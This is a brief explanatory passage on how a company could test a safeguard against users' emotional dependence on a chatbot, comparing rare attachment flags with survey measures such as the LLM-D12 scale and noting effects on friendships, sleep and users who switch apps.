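The company can test whether a safeguard works by giving it to a random half of users first. Rare flags are a poor outcome measure for such a trial because chance variation can hide a real effect. If the company has 100,000 users and 0.15% of them show signs of heightened attachment in a week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, each half would contain about 75 such people. A safeguard that helped a fifth of them would reduce the count in one half to about 60, but a difference of 15 could easily arise by chance. Survey scores are more sensitive. If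 the company surveyed 1,000 people in each half, and their scores varied as much as those in the Turkish sample, a one-point difference on an LLM-D12 subscale would be easy to distinguish from chance.

The survey should also cover friendships, sleep and how users cope without the app, because a safeguard can reduce measured reliance by driving people away. If a user switches to another app, their conversations no longer appear in the company's figures, and a follow-up message a month later may be the only way to learn that nothing has improved for them.
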